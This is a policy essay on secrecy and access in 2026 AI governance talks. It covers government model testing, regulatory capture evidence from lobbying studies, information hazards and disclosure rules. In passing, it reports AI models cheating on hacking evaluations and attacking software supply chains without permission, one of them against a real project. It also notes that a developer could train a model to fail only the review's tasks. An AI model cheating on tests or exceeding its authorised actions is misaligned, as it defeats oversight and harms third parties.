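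Defenders of closed talks usually draw too broad a conclusion from aviation. NASA publishes pilots' safety reports but keeps their names secret, and pilots accept this because readers can rarely tell who wrote them. The frontier AI industry is too small for this to work. Only six companies signed the Accord, and if a government published an anonymous report about AI agents breaking into a model-sharing platform, most readers would quickly know whose agents they were. Officials could delay the report, describe the flaw in general terms or combine several cases, but each of these would make the report less useful to other developers.

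The separation between NASA and the FAA is easier to copy, but the United States has not copied it for AI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026 over a jailbreak. A company with a similar flaw might well hesitate to tell CAISI about it, even if the staff kept secrets carefully. Britain's AISI is better placed to hear about such flaws because it is not a regulator, although it is still part of a government department.

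### What AI companies have told the institutes

AI companies have given government testers a good deal of material that the public has never seen. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had shared with CAISI and AISI, among other things, unfinished versions of its safeguards, versions of its models with no safeguards, details of how the safeguards worked, and their known weaknesses. OpenAI wrote the same month that it had given AISI access to versions of its models trained not to refuse harmful requests, and to the reasoning of the system that checks conversations for dangerous content. Outside government, the evaluator METR has reviewed evidence about Anthropic's models that the company removed from the public versions of METR's reports.

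These cases show that companies will share sensitive material in confidence, but they are weaker evidence that confidentiality makes companies admit embarrassing things. People could misuse a model without safeguards, so a company would keep it from the public even if it had nothing embarrassing to hide. The accounts also come from the companies, which chose what to mention. Neither the companies nor the institutes have published a list of what the testers asked for and did not get.

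The institutes also learned a lot that companies had not told them. CAISI discovered the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI announced in 2025, and OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. However candid OpenAI was, it could not have disclosed these problems, because it did not know about them. Officials learned more from access to the model than they would have from a frank conversation. Access also makes companies' statements more reliable, since a company has less reason to exaggerate how well a safeguard works if it knows CAISI will test it.

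Confidentiality did not always bring access. Some companies were slow to give the early access promised at Bletchley, even though they had been asked only for private testing. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know which tests the British institute would run, how long they would take, and what would happen if the testers found a risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Confidentiality does not remove the obstacles they described, which were delay, uncertainty and extra work.

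Access improved once the companies and the institutes had agreed on terms. The two institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published joint reports on them in late 2024. Both companies kept working with the institutes afterwards, so the institutes can evidently publish some findings without losing access. It is less clear whether the companies would have continued if the results had been alarming.

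The hardest case is a serious fault that only the company knows about and that officials would not find in a short test. The evidence from central banks and laboratories does not cover this case, and the evidence from aviation covers it only in part, because a pilot's mistake often leaves a trace on radar or in a flight recorder. Rather than rely on companies to volunteer such information, California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to send the state confidential summaries of some of their risk assessments.

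## Whether private access changes the rules

Officials who learn more from companies in private also hear more about what those companies want. Critics of the closed AI talks expect the rules to favor the companies as a result, but they can't prove it, because nobody outside the talks knows who asked for what. The best evidence comes from banking, transport and other fields where researchers could find out who had spoken to officials and what the officials did afterward.

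### How access becomes influence

A company has most to gain from access before officials draft a rule, while they are still deciding what kind to make. The US Federal Reserve's limit on debit card fees shows how hard it is to undo those early choices. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. According to *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020), the staff could have written general standards and let the card networks set the fees, but they chose a price cap. They surveyed 131 banks about their costs and proposed 12 cents per payment, the median. Several Fed governors doubted that the Fed should set prices, the Fed received 11,000 comments, and a bill to repeal the measure nearly passed the Senate. The final rule raised the cap to about 21 cents but did not remove it. A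 bank that wanted a different kind of rule had to persuade the staff in the first few months.

A company may also be the only source of a fact that officials need. An official deciding how long a safety review should last must know how long the tests take, and may have nobody to ask except a company whose product is waiting for approval. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for the dominant companies. Government testers such as CAISI and AISI reduce this dependence, though they too rely on companies for access to unreleased models.

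Companies can also influence the wording of a rule, and a single definition may determine which competitors the rule covers. Visa and Mastercard wanted the Fed to count American Express and PayPal as debit card networks, which would have put them under the same restrictions. The Fed decided that they weren't networks, so the restrictions didn't apply to them. The 2026 framework's definition of a covered frontier model could similarly determine which AI companies it covers.

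People also move between companies and government. An official who used to work for a developer, or hopes to, may see a problem as developers do without anyone asking for a favour, but may also be the only person in the office who has trained a model. *Presence and influence in lobbying* (Ban and You, 2019) covers lobbying by more than 2,900 organisations over the Dodd-Frank Act. Organisations that met officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, or that had hired its former staff, were more likely to be cited in its final rules. Citation is weak evidence of influence, since agencies also cite arguments that they reject.

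### Telling capture from expertise

Private access also gives officials useful knowledge, so showing that a company had access is not enough to show capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding standard for critics. They should say what the public interest required, show that the policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused the move.

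Suppose a company tells officials that a 90-day review of its models is too long, and the officials cut it to 30. If the government's own testers say they can finish in 30 days, the company probably gave good advice. Agreement from a rival that stood to gain from the company's delay would also be reassuring. Capture becomes more plausible if the testers wanted all 90 days and the officials consulted nobody else and gave no reason for the change. An investigator would also want to know whether the officials had already rejected the same argument from someone who didn't get a private meeting.

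To run these checks, an investigator needs successive, dated drafts and some record of what each side asked for. Studies of lobbying usually have less evidence. Most can show that people who met officials tended to get more of what they wanted, and some can estimate how much more, but they rarely show whether the public was worse off as a result.

### What private contacts are worth

American agencies generally don't have to record what lobbyists tell them before they publish a proposed rule, so *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2012) used a telephone survey. It covered 19 rules from seven transport agencies. Each had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency describes a problem and invites comments before it drafts a rule. Of the people called who had sent comments, 133 agreed to take part. When asked whether they had also talked to officials off the record, 126 answered,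 and 49 of them said they had.

Yackee's coders then judged whether each agency had moved towards more or less regulation, and whether each person had wanted that direction. With other factors held constant, a private contact raised the estimated probability of getting the desired direction from 58 to 82 percent. The effect seemed stronger for the seven rules that agencies eventually withdrew than for the 12 they completed, though the samples were small. If that pattern is real, private lobbying may matter most where it is least visible, because outsiders have nothing to object to when a rule never appears.

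The measure is crude, since it records only the direction of a change. About half of the respondents wanted less regulation and got it, which could have happened without any lobbying. Some were also recalling conversations from years earlier. Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made up 39 percent of the people with private access, and businesses made up 31 percent. Businesses rated their own influence lowest. People who spoke to officials privately were 52 percent more likely than the others to have supplied data or scientific studies, and 62 percent more likely to have suggested wording, so they may have succeeded partly because they knew more.

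Researchers have better records for the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews important regulations before agencies issue them. Since 1993 it has had to log its meetings with outsiders about the rules under review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 final rules from January 2005 to June 2011, of which 126 attracted lobbying during the review. They compared the text of each rule before and after the review, using plagiarism-detection software to measure how much had changed.

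In the rules that attracted lobbying, the average change was 18 percent. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with a further 0.6 percentage points of change, and each meeting attended only by industry with a further 2.3. The estimated effect of meetings attended only by public interest groups was larger, at about 5 points, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) notes that these groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, so the result doesn't show that their meetings had no effect.

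One of Haeder and Yackee's examples shows why a changed text doesn't settle the question of capture. A group connected with the pharmaceutical industry asked OMB to delay a rule's effective date for a widely used asthma drug, and the final rule gave it another year. No public interest group had lobbied. Patients may have needed the extra year as much as the manufacturer did. A word count cannot show whether they did, or whether lobbying caused the change rather than lobbyists turning up for rules that were already likely to change. Haeder and Yackee used a statistical correction for the second problem, but still wrote that the association "may or may not be causal".

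Financial regulators chose to publish logs of their meetings on the Dodd-Frank Act, including those held before they proposed a rule, which gave researchers a rare record. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, examined the logs of five agencies on the Volcker Rule, which restricts risky trading by banks. From July 2010 to October 2011, financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for 93 percent of the contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone appeared 27 times. Unions, campaign groups and research organisations, together with Paul Volcker and the rule's two Senate sponsors, appeared 31 times. These figures count attendances, so a single meeting with several banks counts several times. The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, found a similar imbalance at three agencies over about two years. Twenty big banks and banking associations appeared 1,298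 times, while groups that favoured tighter rules appeared 242 times.

Krawiec had expected some firms to argue against others. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks, so they might have supported tight limits on the banks. Instead they asked for exceptions and delays to protect their own business. The public could also take part, but 91 percent of the roughly 8,000 letters received were nearly identical copies of one form letter. The logs show who had the officials' attention but not whether the officials gave way, which Krawiec left to later research.

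Libgober tried to use share prices to test whether private access changes the rules. If investors think a proposed rule is better for a company than they had expected, its shares should rise when the news comes out. He took 904 meeting logs from the Fed, identified the listed companies in them, and followed share prices minute by minute after the Fed announced 52 proposed rules. Companies that had met the Fed before a proposal gained more than $10 billion in total within three hours. Their closest competitors among the companies that had not met the Fed also gained, but less. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion to the companies that had met. When the Fed announced final rules, companies that had sent public comments did no better than their closest competitors.

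Libgober's explanation is that staff have the most freedom to choose before they propose a rule, when only those with meetings can reach them. By the time comments arrive, staff have already put work into one design. He was cautious about the cause because the companies that did not meet officials may have had reasons that also affected their share prices. Some companies that did meet officials lost ground to their rivals. A higher share price shows that investors thought the company had gained, which could happen under a good rule or a bad one.

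A more recent study, *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, suggests that a public stage in rulemaking removes much of the advantage. It used a language model to sort about 395,000 positions from letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. Companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average writer to agree with the proposed text, and companies that had met SEC officials were a further 7.2 points more likely to agree. In the provisions the SEC finally adopted, the companies' advantage was only 1.2 points. The increase associated with meetings was even larger for small investors, but only 1 percent of their responses came with a meeting, compared with 15 percent for companies. The researchers measured agreement rather than its cause and did not claim to have found regulatory capture.

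If the same pattern holds for AI, the lack of a public stage for the 2026 framework mattered more than the private meetings about it.

### What is known about AI companies

Haeder and Yackee, Krawiec, and Libgober could study private meetings because officials had recorded them. No comparable log exists for the AI talks, and even Yackee's telephone method would be difficult to use, because it started from a public list of people who had sent comments.

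The closest substitute for direct evidence is a set of interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on American AI policy how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts mostly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Their opinions can help researchers decide where to look, but they are not proof that a particular company changed a particular rule.

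The experts' worry differs from the coalition's 2026 fear that rules would entrench the largest companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argued that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. If that is right, an investigator should look first for texts that became shorter or weaker after companies complained.

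The executive order of June 2026 is the most obvious candidate for a case in which private access changed the rules. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the security risks of advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with their trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21, but he called off the ceremony after technology leaders had gathered for it at the White House (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). He said that he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders had preceded the decision. Twelve days later Trump signed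 a narrower order with a review of up to 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

The sequence fits the critics' account, and a company worried about delays would have welcomed the change. But Mitchell's report of the calls is second-hand, and nobody has published what the callers asked for. Cooper and colleagues thought the cut reflected concerns inside the White House as well as in industry. More than two weeks before the cancelled ceremony, Axios had described an internal dispute between economic and national security officials, so some of Trump's staff may have wanted a shorter review anyway. The leaders who came to watch him sign were presumably willing to accept the broader version, so the industry may also have been divided.

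It is also unclear whether the public lost out. Trusted partners can use a model to strengthen their defences only after the review, so the earlier draft could have made them wait two months longer if it had the same sequence. But testers may need that time to find a dangerous ability that doesn't show up at first.

The withheld draft order of May 24 dates from three days after the cancelled ceremony. If it is a version of the June order, comparing it with the 90-day draft would show whether the cut came in those three days or later. To learn who asked for the cut, an investigator would also need notes of the calls, if anyone took them.

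In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper through a records request and reported on it in June 2023. By then the European Parliament had approved a text without the earlier wording treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties, so OpenAI's paper cannot explain the change alone. But because the paper became public, readers could at least compare the company's private request with the result.

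In California the request was public almost from the start. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to a state legislator proposing changes to a bill on AI safety, and in August the legislature adopted several of them. One limited the state's power to sue a developer over poor safety practices before any catastrophe had happened. Critics could say that Anthropic had weakened the bill, and supporters could say that it had made the bill workable. Both could quote the letter. (The governor vetoed the bill that September.)

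### The case for listening to companies

Defenders of private access can accept most of this evidence and still think the talks worthwhile. Officials who wrote AI rules without asking developers would make avoidable mistakes, such as requiring a test that a company cannot run or setting a deadline that leaves no time to fix faults. A company that points out such a mistake helps both itself and everyone who relies on the rule. None of the lobbying studies separates this kind of influence from the harmful kind.

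Yackee thought government was much better off seeking information from interested parties than ignoring it, and she did not conclude that agencies should stop private conversations. She warned that requiring agencies to record every early contact might make the information harder to get. She also suggested that some early secrecy may be acceptable because the public can comment on most rules later. That reasoning applies better to ordinary regulation than to voluntary AI commitments, which usually have no later comment stage. It would apply to the 2026 framework if the White House had published a draft in August and invited comments before finishing it.

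An open process also lets in other interest groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers, the healthcare industry, media companies and universities among the groups whose livelihoods AI may threaten and who might press a regulator for protection. The rules they seek could also be bad for the public. A small meeting of engineers and officials avoids that pressure, but it excludes the people who would notice if the engineers were wrong.

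Companies can also influence rules through public letters. *Comments that Count* examined those that listed companies sent to the SEC about corporate governance, the rules on how companies treat their shareholders. Most of the letters sided with management, and some led to material changes in the final rules. According to a summary of the research, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025), shares in companies whose letters the SEC cited fell by about 0.7 percent relative to the market over three days, while shares in companies whose letters it did not cite rose by about the same amount. The researchers took this as a sign that managers had won concessions at their own shareholders' expense. Publishing the letters did not prevent this, but it allowed the researchers to trace changes in the final rules to the companies that had asked for them.

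## How much secrecy dangerous capabilities require

Publishing everything about a test of an AI model could be dangerous, because the testers may have recorded how to break into a computer system or get round a model's safeguards. Publishing a company's letter about shareholder rules carries no such risk. How much of the AI talks has to stay secret depends on how much of the record consists of dangerous details, and on whether officials can separate them from the rest.

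### What attackers, rivals and developers could learn

Test tasks are the problems that evaluators set for a model, such as getting into a simulated company network. An attacker could use a good set of tasks to improve their own model, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* warned that detailed hacking benchmarks could serve as a roadmap for this. A developer who sees the tasks can also train a model to fail only those, so that it passes the review but keeps the ability. If the tasks end up in the internet text that companies collect for training, the model may remember the answers.

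Evaluators have reason to keep test data secret even when the subject is harmless. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, began testing models on image analysis in fields such as genomics, using data that the developers cannot see, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The same month, UK AISI reported cheating by the models themselves in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

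An exact threshold is mainly useful to developers, because a company that knows the score at which a model becomes "covered" can aim just below it. A rival state would learn from the threshold how dangerous a model must be before American officials step in.

Models also find real flaws in widely used software. If a test report describes one, attackers can exploit the flaw until the software's maker fixes it.

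Elicitation methods are ways to draw out as much of a model's capability as possible, such as extra tools, repeated attempts or prompts that overcome its refusals. Publishing a prompt that defeats a public model's safeguards would directly help criminals. Disclosing that a company switched off the safeguards on its own servers for a test is less risky, because outsiders cannot do that.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm, or enables someone to cause it. He distinguished several types. A data hazard lies in specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ. An idea hazard lies in a general idea from which a skilled person can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when publicity points people towards the most dangerous of the facts already available.

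Test tasks and unpatched flaws are data hazards. A definition of "covered frontier model" contains no such data, and the idea that some AI models are good at hacking has been public for years. Attention hazards are harder to dismiss, since an official ranking of models by hacking ability would show criminals which one to try. But Bostrom observed that secrecy can attract attention too, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

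### The bird-flu papers

The best-known modern dispute over publishing dangerous research concerned the H5N1 strain of bird flu. More than half of the people known to have caught it by 2011 had died, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

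In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would get them privately, but nobody found a workable way to share them. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay. Most of them were flu specialists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the group was not neutral.

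The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and learned more about the results, including that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiment had not died. In March it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June. Flu researchers had agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

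No attack has been publicly linked to either paper, and health agencies have used the findings to decide which changes to watch for in viruses from infected animals. The absence of attacks is limited reassurance, because if the papers raised the chance of a deliberate epidemic by a tiny amount each year, 14 years without one would still be likely. Few laboratories could have repeated the work in 2012, and AI may be changing that. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of whether AI agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, because this affects how well restrictions on access work. Instructions for making a dangerous germ may become more harmful over the years as more people become able to follow them.

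### Deadlines for software flaws

Information about a software flaw usually becomes less dangerous with time, and security researchers rely on this in a practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90. If the maker meets that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the repair.

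In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after each report, which company had received it, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. It still withholds the technical details, but the public now learns that private talks about a dangerous flaw are under way.

Disclosure deadlines seem to speed up fixes. Of 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, makers fixed 351. Fixes took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, but companies may have been getting faster for other reasons. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence by comparing flaws that had become public with flaws that had not. At any given moment, disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch.

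Disclosure can also help attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used records of attacks on decoy computers. When a software maker patched a flaw that had been secret until then, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. A likely reason is that attackers study the patch to find the flaw, then target people who haven't installed it.

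Keeping a software flaw secret can also cause harm. The NSA, whose director now decides which AI models the framework covers, reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for several years without telling the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency. In April, hackers who had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw published it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread across the world and disrupted hospitals in England. Windows users could not protect themselves while the flaw was secret, although many victims had also not installed the patch in the two months it had been available.

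Coordinated disclosure suits some AI problems better than others. A disclosure deadline gives a company a reason to fix a jailbreak quickly, but the company cannot patch a model's general knowledge of biology in the same way, especially once people have downloaded the model.

### Four questions for each item

These cases suggest a test that officials could apply to each item in a record:

1. **Added knowledge.** How much would the item tell attackers that they don't already know or couldn't easily find out?
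2. **Benefit.** How much would defenders and the public gain from it?
3. **Time.** Does the harm fade, and what event ends it?
4. **Separation.** Can officials cut the harmful part out of the record?

Officials have no security reason to withhold an item if attackers would learn almost nothing new from it. If it would help attackers, officials can remove the harmful part or wait until the harm has faded before releasing it. Lasting secrecy makes sense for items that would help attackers for years and that officials cannot usefully edit, unless defenders need them even more.

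| Item | Help to attackers | Benefit of publishing | Does the harm fade? | Can officials cut it out? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a covered model | Almost none | Large | Little harm to fade | Yes, by removing any exact score | Publish |
| Exact threshold | Little; it mostly helps developers avoid review | Moderate | When officials replace it | Yes | Withhold while in use |
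| Benchmark tasks | Large for realistic tasks | Large for researchers, small for others | When evaluators retire the tasks, if the methods no longer work | Yes | Withhold, but describe them |
| Scores | Small | Large | Within months, as other models catch up | Yes | Publish |
| Unpatched flaws | Very large | Large once a fix exists | After users install the patch | Yes | Withhold until then |
| Trusted partners | Moderate | Large for competitors and customers | Mostly on the model's release | Yes | Publish on release |
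| Attendance lists | Almost none | Large | Little harm to fade | Yes | Publish |

The worry that developers will design around the definition of a covered model hardly justifies keeping the 2026 definition secret, because the three developers with the most to gain from designing around it had already commented on the draft.

Publishing scores requires more care than the table suggests. Scores don't teach anyone to hack, but reporting that a public model has weak safeguards invites misuse. Governments have sometimes accepted that risk. On July 23, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that the new Chinese model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Its maker, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model within four days. Businesses needed the warning before then, and criminals could have discovered the weakness by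 trying the model.

Scores also go out of date quickly. In July UK AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. If that gap holds, keeping the best closed model's abilities secret is useful for less than a year. The institute cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

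The case for keeping trusted partners' names secret is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. A thief who wants an unreleased model could use the names to target the partner with the weakest security. The June order in the Federal Register requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organizations can defend themselves as well as an AI company can. But most of this danger ends once the company sells the model to the public. Until then, officials could publish the number and type of partners, for example three banks and a power company.

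Publishing the positions that companies took is usually harmless. According to a Politico report that Campus Technology summarised, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google jointly asked the White House to let developers keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference. The White House agreed. Knowing this doesn't help hackers, and it shows the public one request that the companies made and the government granted.

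### The arguments of 2026

The strongest claim for secrecy is the government's warning of "grave damage" in the October letter that Bot Mutiny summarised. The phrase doesn't match the wording for any of the government's classification levels. Under Executive Order 13526, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised it in another case, information is Top Secret if its release would cause "exceptionally grave damage", Secret if it would cause "serious damage", and Confidential if it would cause "damage". The wording may be a slip, but it leaves unclear how dangerous officials think the records are.

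The same order requires officials to mark which portions of a classified document are secret and which are not. If they classified the seven-page framework properly, its markings already show, paragraph by paragraph, what they could release. Protect Democracy had asked them to state what proportion of each document they could not release and how that material was spread through the text. They replied that they could not reasonably separate any part for release.

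Officials may have classified the framework only after August, when The Next Web reported that it was unclassified. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a document even after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. It forbids them to classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Nobody outside the government can tell whether either happened here.

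A court may not settle whether disclosure would damage national security. Judges in Washington defer heavily to the executive on such questions, and the appeals court there has told them to consider only whether an agency has plausibly asserted that it classified the information properly. The government could therefore win with a weak argument about harm.

The leaked details of the framework do little to support the claim. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that reviews last up to 30 days, that officials log everyone who uses the model, or that several agencies share the work. The rest of the text may contain a threshold or describe how the government protects the models it holds, which could justify keeping those passages secret. There is a stronger case for keeping the 28 messages that name trusted partners secret, at least until the companies release the models concerned.

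Senator Budd argued in his June 26 letter that published findings help researchers and the people who build benchmarks as well as businesses. On this view, publication also improves the government's own tests, because outsiders can find mistakes in them. But Budd did not explain which findings CAISI should hold back. His main example was DeepSeek, a Chinese product whose flaws an American official can publish at little political risk. Deciding whether to publish flaws in an American product is harder.

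Londoño of the Cato Institute, who proposed targeted restrictions, added practical reasons for openness. When a reviewed model causes trouble, a business that uses it needs to know whether the fault lies in the model or in how the business set it up. He also warned that people would suspect political favour behind every approval, and asked whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

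His proposal lists evaluation criteria among the things that are safe to publish, but that depends on how exact the criteria are. Officials could publish that they check whether a model can take over a company's network without help. They might reasonably withhold the success rate that would lead them to act, since a developer could aim below it. Withholding only the sensitive details takes more work than full secrecy or full publication, because someone has to review the text line by line.

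The government already accepts that some of this testing need not be secret. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the renamed unit is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security, including those related to hacking, biology and chemical weapons. In late 2026, NIST was inviting public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

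### Results that stayed public

The June halt to CAISI's reports was to last while officials carried out Trump's order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But CAISI kept publishing reports on Chinese models. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found the open-weight model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. The comparisons in these reports also showed readers roughly how good the American models were.

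CAISI's joint report with Britain's AISI disclosed less about the American models. The test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Two of the best models completed the whole attack, one in six of ten attempts and the other in seven, but the text of the report did not name them. The report described the test in some detail without explaining how to carry out the attack.

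In the spring, UK AISI published evaluations that named Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It tested GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It kept publishing awkward findings about American models after June. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on.) In October it explained why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried such an attack on a real project.

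Those posts were about how the models behaved. In the spring, AISI had published two blog posts that each measured the hacking ability of one new American model. By late October, it had published no more of these since June. The gap may be a matter of timing, or the institute may have become more careful about American models.

Private evaluators and companies published similar figures. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the independent evaluator Irregular, placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was nearly the same conclusion that CAISI reached, so the government would have protected very little by suppressing its own report.

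In August, Z.ai published the hacking scores of its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. All three companies restricted access to a model that could do harm, but Z.ai evidently saw little danger in publishing the scores.

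No public report has traced an attack to any of these publications. The one serious incident connected with AISI's work came from a test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. The absence of known harm is weak evidence of safety, because a criminal who chose a model after reading its scores would have no reason to tell anyone. The publishers had also mostly left out the realistic tasks and the methods for defeating safeguards, so their record supports publishing scores and general descriptions but cannot show that publishing the rest would be safe.

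## Meeting-disclosure rules in other fields and how well they work

The public learned from anonymous sources who planned to attend the White House briefing of August 4, 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that the White House and all three companies declined to comment. In several other fields, disclosure rules would have required either the officials or the companies to publish an attendance list. Some of these rules are decades old, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how well they work.

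### Notices that the visitors write

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcast and satellite companies in the United States. In 1977 a federal appeals court threw out its rules on pay television and criticised FCC officials for talking privately with outsiders throughout the process without recording the conversations. At the court's order, the FCC produced a 60-page list of those contacts. The court accepted that officials need informal conversations, but found it intolerable that there might be one record for the public and another for insiders. Since then, the FCC has allowed such private, or ex parte, contacts in most rulemakings as long as they are disclosed, according to its *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011).

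The current procedure, in the eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings*, works like this:

1. A person meets or calls FCC officials to argue a point in a pending proceeding.
2. Within two business days, that person files a memorandum online. It must name everyone who took part and summarise the data and arguments. One or two sentences are generally not enough.
3. The person also files any documents shown at the meeting. If a document contains trade secrets, the FCC gets a full copy and the public gets a redacted one.
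4. The officials who were present receive a copy and can ask for corrections.
5. The FCC publishes a list of new filings, normally at least twice a week, so that opponents can respond before the decision.

In roughly the last week before the commissioners vote, outsiders may generally contact them only by invitation, and must file the notice the same day.

Until 2011, a company that met with the FCC had to file a notice only if it said something new. Other parties often didn't know about a meeting, and in many notices companies wrote only that they had repeated their earlier position. AT&T objected that summarising old arguments would waste effort. Consumer groups wanted the FCC to record the meetings, but broadcasters replied that recording would inhibit the flow of information. The FCC decided to require a written notice of every meeting and let its enforcement staff fine people who break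 the rules. It amended the rule twice in 2025 and kept the two-day filing deadline.

The FCC has visitors write the notice of a meeting, which is unusual in American government. Its *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2010) notes that at the Federal Election Commission, the official who hears the argument has to write the summary. The FCC rejected that approach because it would take up staff time and because visitors might dispute the official's version. A company also has a reason to summarise its own argument well, since the FCC can rely only on what is in the file, but it has less reason to mention an awkward question from an official.

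Ireland and Canada also place the duty to report on the lobbyist, and their laws cover the whole national government. Under Ireland's Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015, companies with more than ten employees must file a return within 21 days of the end of each four-month period in which they lobbied ministers, members of parliament, special advisers or top civil servants. The return names the officials, the subject, the result the company wanted, and the method, including emails and phone calls. The fine for a late return is €200, and a court can impose larger fines or, for the worst offences, prison.

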